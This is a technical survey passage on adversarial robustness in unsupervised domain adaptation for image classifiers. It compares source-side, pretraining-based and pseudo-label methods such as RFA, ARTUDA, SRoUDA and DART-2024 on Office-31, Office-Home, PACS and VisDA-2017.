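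Proposition 1 gives an upper bound that may be far above the actual risk even if it is hard to lower, so it does not show that training must fail. The two terms on its right-hand side are also nearly the same as those in TRADES, which balances them with a moderate loss of clean accuracy when labels are available. Two competing terms are therefore not enough to make training collapse. The outcome depends on how well the training procedure keeps predictions on clean images stable.

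By the group's own measure of target risk, adversarial training helped. It raised the network's error rate on clean images from 11.8% to 30.1% but lowered the rate on attacked images from 65.3% to 40.9%, so the total fell from 77.1 points to 71.0. The inequality also implies that disagreement was at least 53.5% before adversarial training but could have been as low as 10.8% afterwards.

The averages also combine very different results. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on the two pairs that involve only camera images, and by an average of 27 points on the four pairs that cross between web and camera images. Target labels were missing in all six cases, so their absence can't be the whole cause. The conflict became severe only when the shift was large, presumably because the source labels are then less informative about the target.

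An earlier paper from the same laboratory shows the same pattern. In *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021) repeatedly attacked a CDAN network to generate perturbed images, using pseudo-labels for the target domain, and retrained the network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Their attack pushed each image towards the class that the network considered least likely, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Average accuracy rose from 28.9% to 67.3% under this attack but fell from 87.7% to 78.9% on clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points or less on D→W and W→D and by about 6 points on A→W, but by 18 points on D→A and 22 on W→A. The original network was right only about 70% of the time on those two pairs, so many of its pseudo-labels must have been wrong. This fits the part of the entanglement argument about entrenched mistakes.

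One of Huang and colleagues' results fits their explanation less well. Their plain adversarial training supervises clean and perturbed source images with labels, and it aligns clean target images with clean source images and perturbed target images with perturbed source images. It does not directly penalize disagreement between predictions on clean and perturbed target images, but their TRADES variant does. If that penalty caused the damage, the TRADES variant should do worse. Instead, it did better on both clean accuracy (78.8%) and accuracy under attack (63.9%). It also did better with the two other standard adaptation methods they tried on Office-31. The penalty can therefore hardly be the main cause, although combining adaptation and robust training in one network may still be harmful.

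Separating domain adaptation from adversarial training does seem to help. Wang and colleagues first trained a DANN network, used it to label the target images, and then ran ordinary adversarial training with those labels. On PACS, this gave 82.0% clean accuracy, slightly more than the undefended network's 81.1%, and 69.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.0% for source-only training. The perturbation budget was only 2/255, which made clean accuracy easier to preserve. Still, the result agrees with the advice of Huang and colleagues, whose method also relies on a frozen, previously adapted network, and with CURDA's results using fixed source features.

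### Why the two sets of results disagree

Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several source domains at once and Zhang and colleagues on one, but this does not explain much of the difference in their results, at least at a small budget. A network trained to be robust on paintings, clipart and product photographs should depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them, yet the single-source networks of Wang and colleagues kept about the same proportion of their robustness on Office-Home.

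The difference in attacks does not explain the conflicting results, because the favourable ones come from AutoAttack and the unfavourable ones from PGD, which is usually weaker. If Zhang and colleagues had used AutoAttack, their source-trained networks would probably have looked even less robust.

The perturbation budget may better explain the difference. A limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change four times as much as the 2/255 limit used for most of the favourable figures. In experiments by Alhamoud and colleagues, even doubling the budget reduced the share of robustness that survived the shift. Yet SRDC kept about two-thirds of its clean accuracy under attack at 8/255, so a large budget does not by itself make source training useless.

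The remaining explanation is adaptation after robust training, which Alhamoud and colleagues did not do. The gap between ADDA and SRDC, with the same source data, budget and attack, makes this the most likely reason for the very low figures. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that adapts a network to clean target images while continuing to train it on perturbed source images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2% on Office-Home, against 29.9% for source-only training, and 44.4% on PACS, against 47.0%. Adaptation therefore did not destroy robustness when training still included perturbed source images. These experiments used DANN at 2/255, so they can't settle what happened to ADDA at 8/255, but they suggest that the order and content of the training steps matter more than whether the network is adapted.

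The CDAN averages are evidence of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy in target training, but they provide little evidence about how much source robustness survives a shift. Huang and colleagues allowed an attack budget of 0.1, about 26/255, and tested on the same target images they had used for training. Their attack was probably weak. Some cells show higher accuracy under attack than without it, and the undefended CDAN network still had 34.7% accuracy, whereas the undefended networks of Zhang and colleagues had almost none left at less than a third of that budget. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.8%.

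Given the ADDA and SRDC results, a network trained on catalogue images and adapted to a webcam needs an attack test on labelled webcam images after adaptation. Neither its robustness before adaptation nor its clean accuracy afterwards would have revealed the 42-point difference.

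## The view that robustness comes from pretraining

Alhamoud et al. and Wang et al. started from networks with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, then added robustness on the small domains. Other researchers ran adversarial training on ImageNet first, then fit the robust network to the small domains using ordinary images.

The main argument for training a robust network before adapting it is that adversarial training needs many images. Office-31 has on average about 91 per class in Amazon, 26 in Webcam and 16 in DSLR, while ImageNet has over a thousand. If resistance to small pixel changes is a general property of a network's features, a developer can train it once on a large collection and reuse it, without needing target labels or perturbed target images. The risk is that adapting the network afterward reduces its robustness, and the ADDA results on Office-31 suggest that the loss could be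 large.

### How much robustness survives retraining

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They took adversarially trained networks, reset the last few blocks of layers and retrained those blocks on clean images. Accuracy under the PGD-20 attack stayed about the same when they retrained only the last blocks, but dropped suddenly once they retrained more of the network. They conclude that a network's robustness comes mainly from the layers that compute its features and much less from the final classifier.

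They then replaced the final layer of a robust ImageNet network and trained only the new layer on clean CIFAR images. Under PGD-20 with a budget of 5/255, the network had 22.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with less than 0.1% for an ordinary ImageNet network treated the same way. Some robustness therefore transferred to a new dataset with new classes.

However, the robust network lost much of its robustness on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 59.1% on clean images and about 27% under attack, so it kept 46% of its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 88.3% on clean images and about 23% under attack, so it kept only 26%. A network of the same design that was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself reached 53.1% under attack.

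With only a few labelled CIFAR-100 images per class, the frozen robust features gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the target, but with more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness. Office-31 looks more like the case with few images, although UDA has no target labels for training the final layer.

UDA methods also usually adjust the whole network. When Shafahi and colleagues adjusted the whole network to transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with almost no constraint on the features, clean accuracy reached 89.1% but accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 fell to 0.6%. To prevent this, they penalized the distance between each target image's new features and its features in the original robust network. At a suitable strength, the penalty gave 79.4% clean accuracy and 17.6% accuracy under attack. Freezing the features gave about the same robustness (17.7%)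 but only 72.1% clean accuracy.

Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, studied the same pair of datasets with a smaller network. They found that robust pretraining helped little against an attacker with full access to the network if later training used only clean images. When training on CIFAR-10 also used PGD images, robust pretraining raised accuracy under PGD by 5.2 points over the 36.1% of a network trained from scratch.

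### Better clean accuracy is a different result

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), another well-known study of robust pretraining, measured clean accuracy rather than adversarial robustness. It compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks after fitting them to 12 new classification datasets. With frozen features, the best robust network scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% for the best ordinary one. On Caltech-256, which is closer to Office-31 because it contains everyday objects, the scores were 85.2% and 82.9%. Retraining all the layers reduced the advantage to about one point on both datasets.

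Transfer to CIFAR worked best with a large perturbation budget in pretraining, while most other datasets needed one about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution was responsible, so they shrank all the datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The results on the other datasets then looked much like those on CIFAR. A strongly robust network ignores fine detail, so it loses little accuracy on images that have none.

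Salman and colleagues note that they studied accuracy on the new task, whereas Shafahi's group studied robustness, so their results do not show that the new classifiers resist attack. Full retraining gave the highest clean accuracy on every dataset, but it also nearly eliminated robustness in the CIFAR experiments.

The theory has the same limit. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, analyse a two-layer linear network trained on several two-class source tasks. In task $t$, an image $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ has the form

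$$x = \eta + y\,B a_t$$

where $\eta$ is noise, $B$ contains a few useful directions that all the tasks share, and $a_t$ determines how task $t$ uses them. The developer estimates $B$ from the source tasks, freezes the estimate and fits a small classifier to labelled target images. The resulting excess error is roughly at most the error in estimating $B$ plus the error in fitting the small classifier.

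If the source tasks all have equally strong signals, ordinary training already estimates $B$ about as well as any method can, and adversarial training brings no gain. If some signals are much stronger than others, adversarial training reduces the influence of the weak, noisy tasks, so the estimate of $B$ depends more on the clear ones. Deng and colleagues prove a similar benefit when the signals are sparse. These results all concern error on clean target images, so the theory could explain Salman's results but does not predict error on attacked images. The theory also assumes a final fit to labelled target images, so it is consistent with the experiments of Alhamoud and colleagues, which found no gain on unseen domains.

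### Robust feature adaptation

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, applied robust pretraining to Office-31 and Office-Home. They first replaced the ordinary ImageNet network in several UDA methods with an adversarially pretrained one and ran adaptation as usual, updating all the layers. Much of the robustness remained, although they had thought it reasonable, given the earlier results, to expect it to disappear.

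It lowered clean accuracy, so the group developed robust feature adaptation (RFA). RFA starts from a student network with only mild adversarial pretraining (a budget of 1), which lowers clean accuracy only slightly. During adaptation, the student also learns from four frozen ImageNet teacher networks with stronger adversarial pretraining. Each training step uses one teacher, chosen at random.

A teacher cannot supply class scores for Office-31, because it learned the classes of ImageNet. RFA uses the teacher's view of which images are alike instead. Each step takes a batch of $b$ images, half from the source and half from the target. At layer $l$, the student and the teacher each turn the batch into a matrix $Q^l$ with one row per image. The product $Q^l Q^{l\top}$ is then a $b$ by $b$ table of similarities between images. After scaling each row to length one, which gives $G^l_S$ for the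 student and $G^l_T$ for the teacher, the loss compares the two tables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFA}} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{b^2}\,\big\|G^l_T - G^l_S\big\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ means that the loss adds up the squared differences between matching entries. If the teacher's features for a catalogue mug and a webcam mug are similar, the student's features for them should be similar too. The full objective adds this term, with weight $\alpha$, to the usual classification loss on source images and the loss of the chosen UDA method:

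$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{C} + \mathcal{L}_{DA} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFA}}$$

No term uses a target label or a perturbed image. Adversarial examples are used only in pretraining, which the developer can skip by downloading pretrained networks.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20, in percent. The first three rows average over all source-target pairs and use a ResNet-50 with MDD, the most accurate UDA method tested on Office-31 and Office-Home. The PACS row comes from a domain generalization experiment with the smaller ResNet-18.

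| Collection | Ordinary pretraining | Robust pretraining | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.3 / 1.7 | 80.7 / 67.5 | 84.2 / 74.3 |
| Office-Home | 67.9 / 5.8 | 63.3 / 43.4 | 65.4 / 51.1 |
| VisDA-2017 | 72.2 / 4.0 | 67.7 / 39.5 | 72.9 / 47.7 |
| PACS | 82.9 / 0.6 | – | 81.0 / 44.4 |

Later papers often quote RFA's Office-31 averages of 84.2% and 74.3%. These come from an attack with "ε = 3", presumably 3/255, which is well below the 8/255 that Zhang and colleagues used for CURDA. Robust pretraining alone accounts for most of the gain over the undefended network. RFA then adds 7 to 8 points of robust accuracy on the first three collections and recovers some clean accuracy.

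The advantage of RFA over robust pretraining depends on the UDA method. On VisDA-2017, RFA lowered robust accuracy from 38.2% to 34.1% with DANN and from 22.1% to 21.6% with DAN, and raised it by less than two points with CDAN and JAN. RFA's benefit with DAN, CDAN and JAN was mostly in clean accuracy, which rose by 13 points with DAN but fell slightly with DANN.

### What the pretrained network contributes

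Another VisDA-2017 experiment shows how much the student's own pretraining matters. RFA reached 40.6% accuracy under attack with an adversarially pretrained student but 7.6% with an ordinary one, compared with 4.0% for an undefended network. The teachers alone provided very little robustness, although Awais and colleagues present RFA as a way to distil it from them. The similarity loss uses only clean images, so an ordinary student can match the teacher's similarity table and still react strongly to perturbations.

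The teachers do seem to help a student that is already somewhat robust. When Awais and colleagues raised the weight $\alpha$ from 100 to 1,000 in the published ablations, accuracy under attack rose from 40.1% to 47.7%. Using several teachers instead of one changed robust accuracy by less than a point but raised clean accuracy by three points. Comparing similarities in the loss also mattered. When they matched the student's features directly to the teacher's instead, DANN's accuracy under attack was below 10%.

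Pretraining does not fully explain robustness, because the adaptation method also matters. The same robust ImageNet network had 41.1% accuracy under attack on Office-31 after training on source images only, 42.3% after DAN, 62.4% after DANN and 67.5% after MDD. Its clean accuracy varied much less, from 69.5% to 80.7%. On VisDA-2017, its accuracy under attack was 4.7% without adaptation and 41.7% with CDAN. The adaptation used no perturbed images, yet it made far more of the inherited robustness usable on the target. These results count against a strong version of the pretraining view, in which the small domains contribute nothing, and against the idea that adapting to clean images necessarily destroys robustness.

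Raising the budget used in robust pretraining did not always improve robustness. With MDD on Office-31, raising it from 2 to 4 increased accuracy under attack from 64.6% to 67.5%, but raising it to 8 reduced accuracy under attack to 66.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 75.7% as the budget rose from 2 to 8. The robust-pretraining figures in the table are for the best of five networks on each collection, so a developer without labelled target images to help choose a network might get slightly worse results.

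Robustness survived here but nearly vanished in the CIFAR experiments, partly because the budget here was smaller. The size of the new training set may also matter, since a network can fit a few thousand images without its weights moving far from their pretrained values. After training on source images only, the best robust networks kept 59% of their clean accuracy under attack on Office-31 and 58% on Office-Home, but only 26% on VisDA-2017, which has far more source images. VisDA-2017 also involves a shift from synthetic to real images, so these figures can't separate the effect of that shift from the effect of training set size.

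### Web-scale pretraining

ImageNet is now small by the standards of pretraining. CLIP, a widely used network, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the web. It consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, trained to give a picture and its description similar features. To classify an image $x$ from a new domain without any training images from that domain, a developer writes a short text $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a mug", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity between $\phi(x)$ and $\psi(t_k)$.

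Scale alone has not made CLIP robust to small perturbations. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe the original network as completely non-robust. They tested it as the image encoder of LLaVA, a system that describes pictures and answers questions about them. Perturbations with a budget of 2/255 reduced LLaVA's average score on four datasets from 76.2 to about 2.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes a network to misclassify. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in network size with one about 13 points lower. Over the whole range of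 data, the fitted success rate falls only from about 36% to 23%, and part of that fall is probably due to network size, since networks trained on larger datasets tended to be larger.

Most CLIP networks did worse than the trend predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of web-collected data. The best results came from DINOv2 networks, which were trained on a smaller, curated collection. The attacks were visible changes such as geometric masks, corruptions and artistic renditions, with no limit on pixel changes and no access to the network's gradients, so these figures are not comparable with PGD or AutoAttack results.

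CLIP does gain robustness from a fairly short round of adversarial training. The first method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder on perturbed ImageNet pictures so that each one stays closest to the text for its true class. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this distorts the features of classes outside ImageNet, and they propose FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

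The loss keeps the features of the perturbed image $z$ close to those that the original, frozen CLIP encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ computes for the clean image. These features serve as a fixed reference, as the frozen source features do in CURDA. Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

Much of the resulting robustness carried over to other images. With encoders trained at 2/255, LLaVA's average score under attack at the same budget was 33.2 with FARE and 28.3 with TeCoA. Its average clean scores were 71.1 and 61.6, respectively. These averages combine caption scores with answer accuracy, so they are not percentages of images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also describes robustness in classification transferring from the fine-tuning dataset to others without further training.

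How much robustness transfers depends on the method. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 23.8 points higher robust accuracy than FARE across a range of datasets, but 3.4 points lower clean accuracy. The perturbation budgets are also small. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), which compares several of these methods, trains at 1/255 and 2/255. Robustness at 2/255 gives little assurance of robustness at 8/255, which is common on Office-31.

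The new datasets in this work mostly introduce new classes or tasks, whereas Office-31 keeps the same classes and varies how the images were taken. The two domains in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) are images and text, rather than two kinds of image. SFT+RL, a method from Desale and colleagues that adapts CLIP to target images, is closer to Office-31's shift from catalogue to webcam images.

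### Whether pretraining favours web-like images

ImageNet, CLIP's training data and the Amazon images all come from the web, but the Webcam images do not. Robustness inherited from pretraining on web images might therefore protect a model better on the Amazon images than on the Webcam images. The view would then be weakest for real-world images, where a developer needs the robustness. None of these studies tests this objection directly, but some of their results are relevant to it.

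Shafahi and colleagues found that robustness transferred better between more similar datasets, which supports the objection in principle. But their clearest comparison was between different classes from the same image collection. They trained a robust network on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and then retrained its final layer. Accuracy under attack was 25.2% on the same classes and 15.9% on the other half.

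Clean accuracy shows little sign of a web advantage. Awais and colleagues also ran RFA with very mildly robust networks, to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The largest gains on Office-31 were on the two pairs with Amazon as the target, 4.9 points on D→A and 3.3 on W→A, compared with 1.4 on A→W and 0.9 on A→D. But the Amazon targets had more errors to correct, and RFA removed similar shares of the errors on both kinds of target, 18% and 13% on the Amazon targets and 16% and 11% on the camera targets.

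PACS offers a rough check on whether similarity to the pretraining images improves robust accuracy. Photographs should be the domain closest to ImageNet, and clean accuracy was highest there, at 94.6%. Under attack, however, RFA kept 40.0% accuracy on photographs, compared with 62.8% on sketches, 51.6% on cartoons and 23.2% on art paintings. Similarity to the pretraining images evidently did not determine which domain was most robust, but sketches may be easier to defend regardless of pretraining, which could hide a real advantage for web images.

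A direct test would adversarially pretrain one network on web images and another on an equal number of images from ordinary cameras, then compare their retained shares on Amazon and Webcam. If the web-trained network did relatively better on Amazon and the camera-trained one on Webcam, the objection would be right.

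## Methods that train robustness on unlabelled target images

Someone who wants to fool a webcam classifier will perturb webcam images, so the most direct defence is adversarial training on webcam images. Under UDA, the developer has these images but not their labels. The evidence for training on target images is clearest where the shift is large. On VisDA-2017, Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks against AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Averaged over both directions of transfer, accuracy was 28.5% after adversarial training on source images alone and 69.6% after training on target images.

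A developer can replace the missing label with the network's own prediction for the clean image, or with the output of a second network already adapted to the target domain.

Two unrelated methods of this kind share the name DART. Wang and colleagues developed DART-2024, and Huang and colleagues developed DART-2025.

### The clean prediction as a stand-in for the label

Lo and Patel compared several ways of perturbing unlabelled target images, using VisDA-2017 and a DANN with a ResNet-50. They trained and tested with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, at "ε = 3" (presumably 3/255). FGSM is so weak that even the undefended network kept 21.2% accuracy, so the results are better for ranking the methods than for judging how robust each one is.

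Their main idea, inspired by the label-free penalty in TRADES, is to use the network's prediction on the clean image in place of a label. Here $p(x)$ is the network's output on image $x$. The attack looks for the perturbed image $\tilde{x}_t$ whose output differs most from that of the clean target image $x_t$, and training then reduces the difference. The accuracies below, in percent, depend heavily on how that difference is measured.

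| Adversarial training | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 21.2 |
| Labelled source images | 62.9 | 27.1 |
| Target images with pseudo-labels | 33.1 | 27.1 |
| Target images, absolute difference | 56.2 | 15.8 |
| Target images, squared difference | 51.3 | 26.0 |
| Target images, KL divergence | 67.1 | 35.0 |

KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was clearly the best choice. Lo and Patel built their method, ARTUDA, around it:

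$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(p(x_s),y_s\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x}_t),\,\overline{p(x_t)}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{DA}(x_s,x_t)+\mathcal{L}_{DA}(x_s,\tilde{x}_t)$$

The first term is the classification loss on labelled source images. The last two are DANN's alignment loss, applied once to clean and once to perturbed target images. The bar in the second term means the training step treats the clean prediction as a constant. The penalty therefore can't directly pull a correct clean prediction towards a wrong one, which was the shortcut Zhang and colleagues described. But both predictions come from the same weights, so the penalty could still do this indirectly.

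Aligning the clean target images as well as the perturbed ones raised clean accuracy from 67.1% to 73.0% and accuracy under attack from 35.0% to 39.4%. Adversarial training usually raises one but lowers the other. Lo and Patel explain that the clean prediction is the training signal here, so anything that improves it also improves the defence. Adding perturbed source images raised accuracy under attack by another two to three points but lowered clean accuracy by about ten, and Lo and Patel left these images out.

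The composition of the training batches also affected the result. Most networks of this type use batch normalization, which rescales features using their mean and variance within the current batch. With source, clean target and perturbed target images in one batch, the network reached 69.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.4% under attack. Lo and Patel chose this arrangement for ARTUDA.

The Office-31 results for ARTUDA cover only D→W. Under a three-step PGD attack at the same budget, ARTUDA had 96.5% clean accuracy and 92.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 95.3% and 68.2% for conventional adversarial training. But D→W is a shift between two cameras photographing the same objects. On Art→Clipart in Office-Home, ARTUDA and TRADES had similar accuracy under attack (41.3% and 41.6%), but ARTUDA had higher clean accuracy (54.0% compared with 49.3%).

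Huang and colleagues later ran ARTUDA on all six Office-31 pairs with a nominal budget of 0.1, or about 26/255. Its accuracy on D→W was 88.8% on clean images and 86.6% under AutoAttack, but on A→W it was only 47.7% and 45.2%. An ordinary CDAN network had 94.2% clean accuracy on A→W in the same tests. The clean prediction seems to be a good substitute for the label when the domains are close, but not when the model moves from catalogue to webcam images.

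### Pseudo-labels from an adapted network

The simplest alternative, which Wang and colleagues used on PACS, is to label the target images with an already adapted network and then run adversarial training on those labels.

Lo and Patel's version of this recipe had only 33.1% clean accuracy, which they blamed on wrong pseudo-labels, but later experiments make that explanation doubtful. Wang and colleagues obtained 77.7% clean accuracy on VisDA-2017 with the same basic recipe at 2/255, averaged over both directions, and Yin and colleagues obtained 69.8% at 8/255. All three groups used a ResNet-50 and an adapted network that was right on a little over 70% of images, so the labels were about equally noisy.

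The training procedures differed more than the labels did. Lo and Patel trained on pseudo-labels and aligned the domains at the same time, using only perturbed target images. Wang and colleagues adapted the network first, then trained it adversarially with its batch normalization layers frozen. They chose the settings using a small labelled set of target images. Neither group tested which of these differences affected the results.

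### When 30% of the pseudo-labels are wrong

On W→A, the CDAN networks of Yin's and Huang's groups classified 73% and 71% of images correctly. At that accuracy, an adapted network would mislabel about 300 of 1,000 catalogue images.

When a pseudo-label is wrong, adversarial training makes the wrong prediction as robust to attack as a correct one. If an image of a mug has the pseudo-label "stapler", the attack changes the image to raise the loss for "stapler". This makes the network less likely to classify the image as a stapler and perhaps more likely to classify it as a mug. The training step then adjusts the network to predict "stapler" for the changed image anyway.

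If the new network learns every pseudo-label and keeps every answer under attack, it classifies 700 images correctly in both cases, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 70% and its retained share is 100%. If it instead keeps 85% of its correct answers under attack, its robust accuracy is 59.5%. Wrong pseudo-labels then account for 30 of the 40.5 points of error, and the attack accounts for the other 10.5. Raising label accuracy from 70% to 80% would increase robust accuracy to 68%, while raising the retained share from 85% to 95% would increase it to 66.5%.

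The new network may not copy all of the labelling network's mistakes. If the 300 errors are scattered at random over 31 classes, most mugs are still labelled "mug", and the new network may learn the majority pattern and correct some of the errors. But if the labelling network calls every mug of a certain shape a pen holder, the new network has no correctly labelled mugs of that shape to learn from. Domain shift probably causes many consistent errors like this, because whole groups of target images look unlike anything in the source.

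Discarding images with doubtful labels lowers the error rate but also removes useful training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and a confidence threshold keeps 600 images, of which 60 are wrongly labelled. The error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the 400 discarded images include 160 with correct labels, and these are likely to be the unusual images on which training would help the network most.

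The new network's clean accuracy is usually close to that of the network that labelled its training images. On W→A, Yin and colleagues' labelling network had 73.3% clean accuracy, while the network trained with the plain recipe had 69.3%, and 60.3% under PGD-20 at 8/255. On PACS, Wang and colleagues' new networks were slightly more accurate than the one that had labelled their images. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that slight label noise may not harm adversarial training and can even help robustness. But an error rate of 30% is not slight, and Wang and colleagues' undefended DANN networks misclassified 43% of Office-Home images.

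### Correcting the labelling network

SRoUDA (Zhu et al., 2023) is meant to improve the pseudo-labels during adversarial training. It starts from the basic pseudo-labelling method, then alternates between training the robust network on perturbed target images with the current pseudo-labels and adjusting the labelling network through meta-learning.

The meta-learning step builds on an existing technique in which a labelling network learns from the progress of the network it teaches. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the robust network and $\phi$ those of the labelling network. In the general technique, one training step on the pseudo-labels $\hat{y}_\phi$ gives

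$$\theta'(\phi)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\,\tilde{x}_t,\hat{y}_\phi(x_t)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The developer then measures the loss of the updated network $\theta'$ on images with known labels and adjusts $\phi$ to lower it. Labels that lead to better performance become more likely. Under UDA the images with known labels would have to come from the source domain, so the feedback is only an indirect guide to errors on the target.

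Results for SRoUDA conflict. Yin and colleagues quote original figures for SRoUDA that average 87.3% clean and 75.8% robust accuracy on Office-31, compared with the 82.6% and 62.6% they measured for the plain recipe. Wang and colleagues found that SRoUDA did worse than the plain recipe on Office-Home, PACS and VisDA-2017, but they gave every method the same image augmentation, which removed the random masking that SRoUDA uses to improve robustness.

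Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that SRoUDA can also be unstable. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 65.7% on W→A but 22.4% on D→A. Both tasks have the same target and the two source cameras are very similar, so the shift can hardly explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues (AAAI 2025) also try to make pseudo-labels more reliable in self-training. They describe their method as combining consistent attention (the parts of an image that most influence the answer) with adversarial refinement, which should also bring the features of the two domains closer together.

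### A bound on the target error, and DART-2024

Wang and colleagues derived DART-2024 from their theorem on target error under attack. For two classes, let $R_T^{adv}(h)$ be the share of target images that a classifier $h$ gets wrong under the worst allowed perturbations, and $\hat{R}_S(h)$ its error rate on a sample $S$ of clean source images. Let $\tilde{T}$ be a sample of target images after perturbation. With high probability, every classifier in the chosen family satisfies

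$$R_T^{adv}(h)\;\le\;\hat{R}_S(h)+\sup_{\tilde{T}}\Big[d(S,\tilde{T})+2\,\gamma(S,\tilde{T})\Big]+r_n$$

The "sup" means the attacker chooses the perturbations that make the bracketed expression largest. The distance $d$ is the usual measure of domain shift, based on how well a classifier can tell two domains apart, but here it compares clean source images with perturbed target images. The remainder $r_n$ accounts for the limited number of images and shrinks as that number grows.

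The term $\gamma$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on the source and the perturbed target together. Standard UDA theory assumes that $\gamma$ is small. That assumption is riskier under attack, because perturbation may give a mug nearly the same features as a stapler, and then no classifier using those features can separate them. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted training to reduce $\gamma$ as well.

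Computing $\gamma$ would require finding a separate best classifier at every step. The current classifier can't have a lower total error than the best one, so the group replaced $\gamma$ with the current classifier's own errors. Substituting $\hat{R}_S(h)+\hat{R}_{\tilde{T}}(h)$ gives

$$R_T^{adv}(h)\;\le\;3\hat{R}_S(h)+\sup_{\tilde{T}}\Big[d(S,\tilde{T})+2\,\hat{R}_{\tilde{T}}(h)\Big]+r_n$$

This version is easier to turn into a training loss, but it guarantees almost nothing. Its right-hand side includes twice the error on perturbed target images, the quantity the theorem was supposed to limit. If the classifier gets half of those images wrong, the bound is at least 100%. The theorem is better understood as a reason to combine these three terms than as evidence that the resulting network will be robust.

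The training loss follows the bound term by term. Let $g$ be the part of the network that computes features, $\Omega$ the alignment loss of a UDA method such as DANN, and $\hat{Y}_T$ the pseudo-labels:

$$\min_h\;\; \mathcal{L}(h;S)+\sup_{\tilde{T}}\Big[\lambda_1\,\Omega(S,\tilde{T};g)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(h;\tilde{T},\hat{Y}_T\big)\Big]$$

The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Unlike the attack in ARTUDA, this one is designed to make target images look different from source-domain images as well as to change their predicted class.

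Training starts from an adapted DANN network, which supplies the first pseudo-labels. Each update runs five PGD steps on the target images, then adjusts the network to lower the loss. The developer periodically checks the network's clean accuracy on the target and, if it has improved, uses the current network to generate new pseudo-labels. In the experiments, this check used a small set of labelled target images, about a fifth of the target domain on Office-Home. The same set was used to tune every method in the comparison. DART-2024's results therefore depend on a few target labels, although it never trains on them directly.

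The table gives average clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, on held-out target images. All networks are ResNet-50s, and the perturbation budget is 2/255.

| Method | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DANN | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on source | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| ARTUDA | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
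| SRoUDA | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |
| Adversarial training on pseudo-labels | 52.7 / 39.8 | 82.0 / 69.6 | 77.7 / 69.6 |
| TRADES on pseudo-labels | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
| DART-2024, clean source images | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
| DART-2024, perturbed source images | 55.6 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 72.2 | 77.6 / 70.6 |

Most of the improvement over source training comes from simple pseudo-labelling. DART-2024 adds one to two points under AutoAttack to the better of the two pseudo-label baselines, and usually a little more in clean accuracy. Earlier studies omitted these baselines, as Wang and colleagues point out, and this made more elaborate methods look better than they were.

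The gain over source training can be larger for individual pairs. On Real World→Product, Desale and colleagues list DART-2024 at 74.0% clean accuracy and 60.2% accuracy under PGD-20 at 2/255. Source-only TRADES had 66.9% clean accuracy and 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD-20.

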